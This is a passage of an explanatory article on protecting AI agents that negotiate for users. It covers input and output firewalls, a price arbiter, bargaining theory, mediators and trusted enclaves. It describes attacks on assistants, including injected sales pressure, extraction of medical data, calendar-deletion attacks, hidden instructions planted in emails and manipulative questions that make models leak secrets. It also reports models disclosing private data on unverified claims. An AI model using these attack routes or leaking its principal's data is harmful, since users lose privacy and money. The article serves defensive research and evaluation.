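One example in the firewall study suggests the judge can give a mistake a high score. A user paid €95, €45 and €180 a month for three insurance policies, or €320 in total. The outgoing firewall turned this into "moderate range (€100–200)", and the assistant gave that range to the insurer's agent when asking for quotes. The judge gave the reply 9 out of 10 for appropriateness. The exact figure stayed private, but the assistant told the insurer something false and might have received quotes for much less cover than the user had.

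The judge can also be strict. It counts "rock climbing and scuba diving" as a leak if the prepared answer is "high-risk adventure activities", although a travel agent may need to know which activities to book. Some of the remaining 10% may therefore be harmless.

### The contribution of each firewall

The first version of the study, which covered only travel, gives some idea of what each part contributes. It used GPT-4o and had a third firewall, on actions. After the assistant made a decision, this firewall checked it against rules learned from earlier attacks, such as staying within the budget, and tried to produce a better answer if it found a violation.

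Abdelnabi and colleagues added protections step by step while the travel agent tried to sell expensive extras. An assistant protected only by a prompt warning about such tactics bought an average of 1.35 extra packages per trip. With the firewalls on data and actions, it bought 0.85, or 0.50 if the action rules came from all four users. Adding the incoming firewall reduced this to 0.40. It also reduced how often the assistant passed over the cheapest option, from 0.60 to 0.30 times per trip. Each figure is an average of 40 runs, so the drop from 0.50 to 0.40 may be chance.

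The data firewall seems to have prevented most of the leaks. When the travel agent asked for medical data, the assistant disclosed it in 70% of runs with no protection, in 35% with the warning prompt, and in none with firewalls on both data and actions. The two firewalls also stopped an attack that got the assistant to delete calendar entries just outside the dates of the trip, which had worked in 45% of runs. In one example, the data firewall had hidden all events outside the trip dates, so the assistant never pursued the deletion.

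The 2026 design has no action firewall, so nothing checks the assistant's decisions. About three quarters of the security attacks that still succeed involve a valid product that doesn't suit the user, mostly in insurance. The incoming firewall removes the sales talk but passes on the offer, because a genuine seller could make the same one. The assistant must then decide whether the user needs the product.

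### Coarser data compared with redaction

Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared their firewalls with an adapted version of AirGapAgent, an earlier defence that uses redaction. A model decided whether each item of the user's data was relevant to the task, and the assistant received the relevant items in full and none of the others. The table shows how often attacks on GPT-5 succeeded for two travel users.

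| What the attacker wanted | Redaction | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Data the task needs in some form | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related data the task doesn't need | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated data | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Any private data | 67.3% | 5.5% |
| A harmful action or purchase | 27.3% | 4.5% |

The first row best supports the case for coarser data. A relevance filter has to let the home address through if the travel agent needs to know the city, and the attacker can then ask for the rest of the address. But even with both firewalls, nearly a quarter of attacks on such data succeeded.

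The comparison does not isolate the effect of making data coarser, because the researchers describe no incoming firewall in the redaction runs. The verifier would have blocked some of the attacker's requests that reached the assistant in those runs. Coarser data also doesn't explain the result for unrelated data, since a good redactor would delete that data entirely. Perhaps the filter judged whole emails or records and passed those that contained something useful. A fairer test would combine redaction with the incoming firewall and let the redactor delete single sentences.

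### An invented price passes

The incoming firewall guarantees that no sentence written by the counterpart reaches the assistant, which receives only numbers, dates, choices from a fixed list, and placeholders for names. An attacker can still try to manipulate the model that converts the message, because that model reads the original. But everything the model produces must pass the verifier, so at worst the assistant receives wrong values in valid fields.

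Jacob and colleagues reached a similar design independently. One model reads untrusted text and a second model acts. The first may pass the second only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. They built an assistant that arranges meetings by email, which is a simple kind of negotiation. The first model reduces the other person's emails to a list of proposed time slots, and the second compares them with the user's calendar. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of such lists so that nobody can encode a message as a series of permitted values. Prompt injection never succeeded against this assistant, or against two others that shopped online and repaired software.

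Neither design can check whether a value is true. If the travel agent invents a price of €89 for a hotel that charges €145, the verifier passes it because it is a valid number. The Berlin example contains a false value even without an attacker. The travel agent mentioned breakfast only for the Marriott, but the assistant's data also list it for the Hampton Inn. The converting model apparently added it, and the verifier passed it because the entry was valid.

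Abdelnabi and colleagues admit that their firewall may make false values harder to spot, because it strips the suspicious sales talk from a fraudulent offer. The placeholders may add to the problem. An assistant that receives "hotel_1" instead of the hotel's name cannot detect that the hotel normally costs twice as much, or that it doesn't exist.

The researchers regard this as ordinary fraud, which markets already handle through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. They suggest checking prices against a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 for a five-star hotel in central Paris. A signed offer would help the user hold the seller to a price, and this firewall could check the signature before rewriting the message. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping assistant, the first model scores each product review, and the second receives only the median scores. This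 limits the damage one dishonest reviewer can do, but it doesn't help an assistant that has only one quote from one seller.

### What still leaks

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every privacy attack that still succeeded and found two main causes. Often the rules let through the right kind of information in too much detail, such as an exact amount instead of a range. In other cases, a permitted field contained free text. For example, an insurer may need a client's recent claims, but the record also listed the equipment and sums involved. None of these attacks got past the verifier or influenced the outgoing firewall, so better rules could in principle stop them.

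A harder problem is that several vague facts can together identify someone. Few families leave from the Paris area with one teenager and one younger child, need wheelchair access, have a member with a strawberry allergy and are busy on both 10 and 12 June. The outgoing firewall makes each fact vaguer separately and does not calculate what they reveal in combination.

The most damaging leak in a negotiation may be one that the rules allow. The travel rules pass on the current trip's budget unchanged, and the incoming firewall accepts a request to confirm it. The family's assistant could therefore tell the travel agent that the budget is €8,000, and the agent would then have little reason to offer a complete holiday for €6,000. The researchers wanted the assistant to disclose what a helpful travel agent needs, whereas a bargaining agent would usually hide its principal's price limit.

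Replacing an exact budget with a vaguer description may not hide it either. In a real estate example, the firewall changed a budget of $450,000 to "mid-range budget". The assistant then rejected a house at $485,000 and asked for options at "$400-450K", which revealed the exact limit to the seller's agent. The assistant may have found the number in the user's own instructions, which do not pass through the outgoing firewall.

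### Offers that fit no field

The fixed fields can also remove information that the user would want. In the Berlin message, they removed the company discount and the mention of the spa, along with the question about the user's employer. If the discount was genuine, 15–20% off three nights at €145 would have saved the user between €65 and €87. Many people would name their employer for that, but neither the assistant nor the user learned of the choice.

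Negotiators often create value with terms that nobody planned for, such as a free late checkout in return for paying early. If the firewall's list of fields has no place for such a term, the assistant receives only part of the offer, or none of it. The operator can add fields after seeing more harmless conversations, but that doesn't help with the first unusual offer. The firewall also deletes arguments, such as a seller's claim that two other buyers are interested, even if they are true.

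Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the approach to work best in domains where people can list most of what the parties need to say. Open-ended work would need more free-text fields, and replacing all of that text with placeholders would leave the assistant little to work with. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that AI agents need free-form communication to take on new tasks, so tighter fields make them somewhat less able to adapt.

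### Extra model calls and a new holder of private data

Each firewall adds one call to a language model per turn. Neither firewall receives the conversation so far, so the calls stay short as the negotiation gets longer. The verifier takes less than a millisecond. The researchers used large models for both firewalls but think smaller ones could work, since the rules leave little to decide. They give no figures for the added delay or cost. If each call took 4.6 seconds, the median Liu measured for a GPT model, the two calls would add about nine seconds to each turn.

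The outgoing firewall also has to read the private data to make it coarser. In the London example, the assistant never received the street address, but the firewall's model did. If that model runs on another company's servers, the company receives everything that the firewall withholds from the assistant. The user would have to trust that company, run a smaller model on their own device, or rely on sealed hardware that keeps the operator from reading the data.

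The firewall's isolation also depends on where its data come from. Abdelnabi and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the user's files, but an inbox contains messages from strangers. Even if a travel agent's chat messages never reach the outgoing firewall, the agent could email the user hidden instructions. The firewall would read that email when the assistant searched the inbox for travel plans.

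## A third party that settles the deal for both sides

With firewalls, the assistant still judges whether a price is worth paying. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a system that takes this decision away from the agents. Babak Hodjat, the IT services company's chief AI officer, built a demonstration in which agents search for offers and talk to each other, but only ordinary code, called the *arbiter*, can set a binding price. The arbiter receives both sides' price limits, so both sides have to trust it to keep those limits secret. Cognizant was demonstrating its own idea and reports no independent tests.

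### How the arbiter sets a price

A purchase takes five steps:

1. The buyer's side creates a *mandate*, a fixed record of what the buyer wants and the highest price it will pay (its ceiling).
2. The buyer's agent may ask sellers about prices, but their answers bind nobody. To buy something, it asks the arbiter to open a negotiation.
3. Each seller's software sends the arbiter a sealed bid with the lowest price the seller will accept (its floor). The seller's language model does not choose the number.
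4. The arbiter returns either a binding offer or a notice that there is no agreement.
5. The buyer approves an offer. Only then does the system reserve the money, confirm that the item is available and issue a receipt.

Hodjat doesn't let the agents fill in the mandate, because language models tend to be too kind and trusting. That rule would have prevented the purchase of a $900 iPhone for someone who wanted to spend $500, if the mandate had contained the right spending limit.

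In Hodjat's example, a buyer with a ceiling of $1,000 wants a holiday package that has a catalogue price of $1,050 and a floor of $910. The arbiter first takes the lower of the ceiling and the catalogue price, here $1,000, and calls it U. If the floor S is above U, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter picks the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

(U − p)(p − S).

This is the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, for two parties with equal bargaining power who value each dollar equally. The derivative of the product with respect to p is U + S − 2p, which is zero when

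p = (U + S) / 2.

The price is therefore ($1,000 + $910) / 2 = $955. Each side gains $45, and the product is 2,025. At $940, the buyer would gain $60 and the seller $30, and the product would be 1,800.

The even split depends on giving both sides equal weight. If the formula squared the buyer's gain before multiplying, $940 would be the best price. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how to divide the $90.

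The catalogue price also affects the result. If the seller listed the package at $950, U would be $950 and the arbiter's price would fall to $930. A seller who expects buyers with high ceilings can earn more through the arbiter by raising its catalogue price, although this may put off customers who pay that price outside the arbiter.

Cognizant acknowledges that the formula covers only price and leaves out timing, quality and cancellation terms. If the buyer's requirements change, the parties need a new deal. In the phone example at the start, Friday delivery added $50 to the possible gain, but this arbiter could not have identified that gain. The agents would have to agree on Friday delivery before asking the arbiter for a price.

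### The agreed price reveals the limits

The arbiter never shows the buyer the seller's bid. But a buyer who knows the formula can calculate the floor from the price and its own ceiling:

2 × $955 − $1,000 = $910.

The arbiter rounds prices down to a whole cent, so the answer may be off by a cent. The seller can recover the $1,000 by doing the same calculation with its own floor. If the result equals the catalogue price, the seller learns only that the buyer's ceiling was at least that high. Sealed hardware or encryption could hide the limits from the arbiter's operator but would not stop this leak, because each side needs to know the price.

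The buyer can also learn a floor without buying anything, because it sees the offers before it approves one. In the holiday example, three travel sites submit bids, and if all three lead to offers, the buyer can work out three floors. It could then reject every offer and open a new negotiation with a stated ceiling of $911, which would lower the price from $955 to $910.50.

Hodjat addressed this kind of probing in a later demonstration, where a personal agent books a room at a fictional hotel. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) explains that the software restricts repeated negotiations for identical booking conditions, so an agent cannot keep changing its offer to find the hotel's floor. A buyer might still get around this by asking about Wednesday to learn the floor for Tuesday, or by using a second account. Hodjat calls the arbiter a "minimum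 viable implementation". Its source code is open, so buyers and sellers can easily find the formula.

### Why a buyer would understate its ceiling

Under the midpoint rule, a buyer can lower the price by understating its ceiling, even if it doesn't know the seller's floor. Every dollar it takes off its stated ceiling saves it 50 cents if the deal still goes through. If the holiday buyer states a ceiling of $920 instead of $1,000, the price falls from $955 to $915. But the buyer risks losing the deal, as it would have if the seller's floor had been $930. In the second-price auction that the Oxford proxy supervised, a bidder has no such reason to lie, because its own bid does not set the price it pays.

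Suppose the buyer thinks the floor is equally likely to be anywhere between $800 and $1,000, and the seller states its floor honestly. The buyer then does best with a stated ceiling of about $933:

| Stated ceiling | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (honest) | 100% | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| $933 | 67% | $67 | $22 | $89 |

The buyer gains $17 on average, but the seller loses $28. Barring agents from filling in the mandate doesn't help, because the person who fills it in has the same reason to understate the ceiling. An audit log would not expose the lie either, since only the buyer knows the true ceiling. Cognizant concedes that Nash bargaining does not guarantee truthful bids and that the system has no safeguard against false limits.

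### What happens when both sides shade their offers

Sellers have the opposite incentive, to overstate their floors. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who submit sealed offers, each choosing its offer with the other's incentives in mind. Under one version of their rules, the two trade at the midpoint of their offers if the buyer's is higher, and otherwise they don't trade. Cognizant's arbiter works the same way, except for the cap at the catalogue price.

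Their best-known example has a seller who values an item at s and a buyer who values it at b. Both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither depends on the other. In one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only if

b − s ≥ 1/4.

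If values run from $0 to $1,000 instead, the two sides trade only if the buyer values the item at least $250 more than the seller does. The phone buyer from the opening example, with a limit of $800, would offer about $617. The seller, with a limit of $600, would ask for $650. They would not agree, although a deal would have been worth $200 to them in total.

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, report that the traders achieve about 84% of the possible gains. Of the pairs who could gain from trading, 7 in 16 (about 44%) fail to trade, but these are the pairs with the least to gain.

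The rule also requires people to walk away from deals they know to be good. If the arbiter revealed the failed offers of $617 and $650, each side could work out the other's limit and see that they had missed a gain of $200. They would want to try again, but if they expected a second chance, they would have less reason to make a serious offer in the first round. A limit on repeated negotiations can therefore make first offers more serious as well as prevent probing, as long as the parties can't make their deal elsewhere.

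### Could a better formula avoid the problem?

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no formula or procedure can avoid it in general. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- One seller has one indivisible item, and one buyer may want it.
- Each knows how much the item is worth to them, but not how much it is worth to the other.
- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known range. The ranges overlap, so trade might or might not be worthwhile.
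- Both sides are *risk neutral*, which means that they care only about their average gain in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

- Each side does best by being honest if the other side is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.
- The two sides trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then.

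An arbiter could charge the buyer the seller's reported floor and pay the seller the buyer's reported ceiling. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. But the arbiter would have to cover the difference. In the holiday example, the buyer would pay $910 and the seller would receive $1,000, so the arbiter would lose $90.

The arbiter could try to recover its losses with an entry fee, but people who were unlikely to trade would refuse to pay it. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that when both sides' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an efficient procedure needs a subsidy of at least 1/6 per pair. The average gain from efficient trade is also 1/6, so the arbiter would have to contribute at least as much as the trades were worth.

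Longer negotiations or cleverer agents would not help. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can design an arbiter that asks both sides for their true limits, calculates what each would have done in the game, and carries out the result. Neither side can gain by lying to this arbiter, because it could then also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which would not have been in equilibrium. This is the *revelation principle*, and it lets Myerson and Satterthwaite cover every possible procedure by studying only those in which neither side can gain by lying.

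The principle also shows how to change an arbiter like Cognizant's so that both sides could safely tell it the truth. If the buyer's value b and the seller's value s are between 0 and 1, the two would trade only if b − s ≥ 1/4, at a price of (s + b + 1/2) / 3. With values from $0 to $1,000, a buyer at $900 and a seller at $300 would trade at about $567, the same price as if both had shaded their offers under the midpoint rule. Each side could still work out the other's limit from the price.

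This honest arbiter would have to refuse a deal between the phone buyer whose limit is $800 and the seller whose limit is $600, even though it knew both limits and knew that a deal would help them both. If it made exceptions, people would again have a reason to lie. It would also need to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed, which the simple midpoint formula does not require. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when values are evenly spread and both sides are free to stay away, no unsubsidised arbiter can achieve more than this one's 84%.

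### An arbiter that wants a profit

Hodjat expects that companies trusted by both sides would have to run such arbiters. Those companies would presumably want to earn money. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated what a broker would do if the buyer and seller could trade only through it. If both sides' values range from $0 to $1,000, the broker earns the most by allowing a trade only when the buyer values the item at least $500 more than the seller does. If the buyer values it at $900 and the seller at $300, the broker would charge the buyer $800, pay the seller $400 and keep $400.

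Under this rule, trades produce only half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of that. The best rule for the traders produces 84% of the possible gains. The broker earns its profit without lying or leaking anyone's limit, so checking whether the arbiter follows its published rules would not reveal a problem. A competing arbiter that charged less would limit the broker's profit, which is one reason to take seriously Cognizant's own warning that an arbiter could become a chokepoint.

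### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem has exceptions that matter in practice. If everybody knows that the seller's floor is below $700 and the buyer's ceiling is above $750, the arbiter can set the price at $720 without asking either side for its limit. Both sides gain, and neither has an opportunity to lie about its limit. A fixed price can also work if each side's value is one of only a few possible numbers. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

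*Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth strongly affects how much they value money. The procedure sometimes has to use chance to decide who gets the item when the buyer and seller value it about equally. This result may be more useful for a family buying a house than for a company buying thousands of phones, since the company can average out its wins and losses.

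More competition is probably the most useful remedy. Ausubel and colleagues describe a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, in which one price balances the stated supply and demand. The loss from misreporting shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders, so doubling the number on each side cuts the loss to about a quarter. Cognizant's buyer can compare offers from several sellers, which gives each seller a reason not to overstate its floor. But the formula still sets every price from one buyer's ceiling and one seller's floor, so the buyer still has a reason to understate its ceiling.

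### A mediator that agents may ignore

Both sides must use Cognizant's arbiter to make a binding deal. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a third party with less power, called a *mediator*. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) defines it as a reliable party that acts for those who give it the right to, following rules it fixes in advance. The mediator can't force anyone to use it instead of acting directly.

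In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show how such a third party can help in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two companies' agents have agreed to swap goods. Each company can ship its goods (cooperate) or keep them (defect). If both ship, each gets 4 points, and if both keep their goods, each gets 1. If only one ships, it gets 0 and the other gets 6.

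The mediator offers to act for either company under two rules. If both delegate the decision to it, it ships both companies' goods. If only one delegates, it keeps that company's goods. The table shows company A's points first:

| | B ships | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A ships** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **A keeps** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

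Without the mediator, company A does better by keeping its goods, because it gets 6 instead of 4 if B ships and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both keep their goods and get 1 each. With the mediator, if B delegates, A gets 0 by shipping, 1 by keeping its goods and 4 by delegating. The same is true for B, so both delegating is an equilibrium.

Company A also takes no risk by delegating. If B keeps its goods, A gets 1 whether it delegates or keeps its own goods. If B ships directly, A gets 6 either way. Both companies keeping their goods is still an equilibrium, but neither has a reason to prefer keeping its goods to delegating.

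The mediator can keep its promise only if it controls what each company does after delegating. If A could delegate and then hold back its goods, B would be exposed again. In this example, the mediator would need to hold the goods in escrow. For a contract between software agents, it might need to hold their signing keys.

### How far mediators can go

In a *symmetric* game, all players have the same options and prospects. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) reports that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that, for every such game, there exists a mediator that can achieve the highest total payoff while still making it worthwhile for each player to delegate. Negotiations are often less symmetrical, and the best strategy may be hard to work out beforehand.

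Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by trial and error, alongside agents that were also learning, in several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and in games about contributing to a shared resource. When they trained the mediator only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes did not delegate to it, because some could do better alone and others could gain by exploiting those that had delegated. Constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent solved this problem. The mediator could also achieve more when agents had to commit to it for several steps at a time.

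Some mediators need to see players' moves as well as who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz looked for stable outcomes, in which no group of players could do better by leaving the mediator together. They found that the prisoner's dilemma is almost the only game in which a mediator can achieve this without seeing the other players' moves. They therefore focus on mediators that see every move, such as one running on a router that all messages pass through. Such a mediator doesn't change other players' messages, but like any monitor, it depends on complete mediation.

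Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies when a buyer and a seller negotiate through a mediator, because they are still playing a bargaining game and the theorem covers all such games that meet its conditions. In the swap, everyone knew the payoffs, whereas a buyer and a seller hide theirs. Mediators can handle private information in some other games. Ashlagi and colleagues let players report it when they delegate, and designed mediators that bid for advertisers in auctions for places on a search page. In many such auctions, including the kind search engines used at the time, where each winner pays the next-highest bid, advertisers do best by delegating and honestly reporting what a place is worth to them, provided that the others do the same.

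A mediator can also harm people outside the game. If the two companies in the table were rival sellers and "cooperate" meant keeping prices high, the same mediator would run a cartel. Ashlagi and colleagues note that economists already call similar coordination among auction bidders "bidding rings".

An intermediary can also act before the agents meet, by influencing which agents their principals choose. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz used average results from earlier bargaining experiments between 13 language models to calculate which model each side would pick. When they restricted both sides to Google's Gemini models, the total payoff rose by about 11%. They excluded one outdated Gemini model because both sides might otherwise have picked it and ended up worse off than with no restriction. When the intermediary instead recommended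 pairs of models and offered vouchers for following the advice, the total rose by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original total.

These are calculations from past averages, and nobody in the study chose a model. A restriction can also leave one side worse off even when the total payoff rises. In a simpler invented example by Madmon and Tennenholtz, a platform bans a tool that looks up market prices and helps one party bargain. The total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the party that loses the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party would have a reason to negotiate elsewhere.

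## Negotiation inside sealed hardware or encrypted computation

Cognizant's arbiter needs both sides' price limits, so the company that runs it could read, leak or exploit them. Two methods can apply the same rules without showing the operator the limits. One runs the arbiter's program in a sealed part of a computer chip. The other encrypts or splits up the limits so that software can calculate with them without anyone seeing them. With either method, each side can still work out the other's limit from a price set by the midpoint rule.

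### What a party checks before it sends a secret

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or *enclave*, is a sealed area of a computer that keeps a running program out of reach of the rest of the machine. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, list three properties of a TEE. Isolation stops other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program. Protected memory keeps the program's data encrypted. *Remote attestation* lets someone on another machine check which program is running.

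Suppose the phone seller wants to send its limit of $600 to an arbiter that runs in an enclave at a cloud company:

1. The seller's software sends the enclave a nonce, here a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of the arbiter's program and signs it together with the nonce, using a secret key stored in the hardware.
3. The seller's software checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, the nonce against the one it sent, and the hash against that of the program it expects.
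4. If all three match, it encrypts the $600 so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and sends it.

The signature shows that a genuine chip produced the statement, and the nonce shows that it is not a replay of an old one. If the operator had changed the program to copy every limit to a file, the hash would be different. Under LGI, an authority had to vouch for the controller's machine, whereas here the chip maker does.

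The hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is any good, so someone has to read the code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) points out that a full check requires access to all the code and to any model it uses. In practice, this restricts verifiable enclaves to open models. A company whose agent runs on a closed model would have to trust part of the system without checking it.

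Enclaves slow language models only slightly, by less than 7% in benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. But an operator may still learn something about what happens inside an enclave by timing a program or measuring its power use. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, for example, so Duddu and He make theirs pad every answer to a fixed length. Researchers have also continued to publish attacks on the hardware itself since 2025, some of which require physical access to the machine.

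### Selling an idea without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave for a negotiation that might otherwise never start. An inventor has to show an idea to an investor to sell it, but the investor can then use it without paying. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described this problem around 1960. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can detect a breach and prove it in court.

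In the model, an idea is worth ω if the investor develops it, and the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of that without the investor. Suppose ω is $1 million and α₀ is 0.4. If the inventor reveals the idea, the investor can take the whole $1 million without paying the inventor. The inventor therefore keeps the idea secret and earns $400,000, and neither of them gets the other $600,000.

With an enclave, the sale takes five steps:

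1. The inventor learns what the idea is worth. The investor doesn't know.
2. Both sides decide whether to send an agent into the enclave. If either refuses, the inventor reveals nothing.
3. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
4. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
5. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent leaves or time runs out, the program deletes the whole session.

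The agents split the gain equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution, so the price is

P = α₀ω + (ω − α₀ω) / 2 = (1 + α₀)ω / 2.

In the example, the investor pays $700,000 and each side is $300,000 better off than it would be without a deal. Cognizant's arbiter would set the same price given a ceiling of $1 million and a floor of $400,000. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the enclave is secure enough and the agents serve their principals faithfully, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price.

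Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade when both sides have private values. Their result doesn't apply here, because the investor's agent sees the idea and can judge its value, and both sides know what fraction of that value the inventor could earn alone. If that fraction were private, the inventor would have a reason to exaggerate it, and some good deals would fail again, because an enclave protects the secrets that principals give their agents but doesn't ensure that what they say is true.

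Deletion may also leave some information behind, because the investor at least learns that the talks failed. The investor could tell its agent to leave after one round if the idea works and after ten if it doesn't, then infer the answer from how long the talks lasted. The program could prevent this by announcing every failure at the same fixed time.

### Budgets for agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that sometimes offers the wrong amount. The inventor's agent refuses offers that are too low, and the budget limits the loss from offers that are too high. Suppose ideas are worth anything up to $1 million and the right price is 60% of an idea's value, so that no idea should cost more than $600,000. The agent's errors are equally likely to be anywhere between some maximum underpayment and an equally large overpayment. Without a budget, the investor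 profits on average as long as the maximum error is below $400,000. A budget of $600,000 raises that limit to $600,000. Half of the negotiations fail in either case, because every underpayment ends the talks.

These errors are random, but an inventor's agent that manipulated the investor's agent would push the errors in one direction. An outside monitor can't help because nobody outside the enclave can read the conversation. The enclave's program can still enforce the budget with ordinary code, and it could check other negotiation rules or rewrite messages as a firewall does. An intermediary can apply rules to a negotiation that its operator can't read if the parties agree on the rules before the program starts.

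An investor can also use its agent's budget as a bargaining tactic. If the investor gave its agent only $500,000, an inventor who could earn $400,000 alone would still gain by selling, but the investor would lose any deal with an inventor who could earn more than $500,000 alone. Stephenson and colleagues add that the inventor's agent could respond by selling only part of the idea.

### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

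The theorem assumes that the idea isn't valuable enough for enclave providers to steal. Stephenson and colleagues estimate the limit for a secret divided among five providers so that any three could recover it. They assume that a single provider's breach has a 0.5% chance of detection and that conspiracies attract extra attention, which gives three conspirators a chance of 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. Each conspirator gains ω/3 if nobody notices and loses an amount C otherwise. The theft doesn't pay if

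0.956 × ω/3 ≤ 0.044 × C,

which means that ω is at most about 0.138C. They set C at $7.5 billion, the value of one provider's entire enclave business in a market with $15 billion in yearly revenue. The limit is then about $1 billion. The inventor of a more valuable idea would disclose only a part worth that much.

Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If a conspiracy attracted no extra attention, the chance of detection would be 1 − 0.995³ and the limit would fall to about $340 million. The calculation also relies on the threat of losing a $7.5 billion business, which deters the providers but not an outside hacker or an employee who plans to leave.

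### Agents cannot tell whether they are in an enclave

An agent will reveal an idea only if it knows that it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, first had language models play the board game Diplomacy with and without confidential negotiations. The players with confidentiality formed fewer and weaker alliances, and Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models didn't believe their negotiations were protected.

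They then had ten models play a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention. They used ten inventions and ran each combination of model and invention five times under each of four conditions, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
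| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, but the effect of a successful check varied by model. Compared with the claim alone, a successful check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.569 to 0.163.

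No agent was actually in an enclave, and the "check" was a tool that returned a prepared answer. Some distrust of the check may be sensible, since an agent only reads text that whoever runs it could have written. It is more worrying that a single unverified claim raised disclosure by almost half, because a dishonest host could easily make the same claim. A principal would do better to have ordinary software verify the attestation before the agent receives any secret.

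The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, paid for the study. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million for secure coordination between agents, with a physical "Arena" where agents will trade, make payments and sell real products. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered teams £100,000 to £3 million, partly for open-source tools that agents can use to negotiate and verify. ARIA now expects to open the Arena in early 2027 instead of the third quarter of 2026, so there is no evidence from it yet on how well such tools work in trade.

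### A language model as the third party

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose making a language model the trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give, and the model must keep nothing after it answers. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, the model would receive two whole numbers and could answer only "first" or "second".

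The proposal is more useful for questions about meaning than for comparing two numbers, which ordinary code could do. In one example, a regulator and a business agree on a model that reads the business's systems and reports only whether the business mishandles personal data. Buyers and sellers could use the same arrangement to check whether a seller's agent misled a buyer about a phone's condition. If ordinary code allows only "yes" or "no" to leave the enclave, a single answer reveals at most one bit of information, even if someone manipulates the model.

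The answer might still be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, whether a graph was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. Its accuracy was 35%, and it recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. It succeeded more often at writing code to check colourings. An arbiter should probably use code for numbers and a model only for questions that code can't answer.

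Many questions also need a longer answer than "yes" or "no", which can contain secrets. Duddu and He tested this with three small open models in an enclave. One party supplied a private document and others asked questions about it. Manipulative questions made two of the models repeat private details every time, and the third did so 57% of the time. The enclave hid these details from the operator but did not keep them out of the models' answers.

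Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check every answer and rewrite any that leaked. Word-for-word leaks fell to about 1%. Reported rates for paraphrased leaks were almost as low, but the judge that counted them was the same type of model as the checker, so it may have missed the same leaks. Both measures cover only details that an automatic detector had marked as private. Answering took two or three seconds, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4.

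### Adding bids that nobody can read

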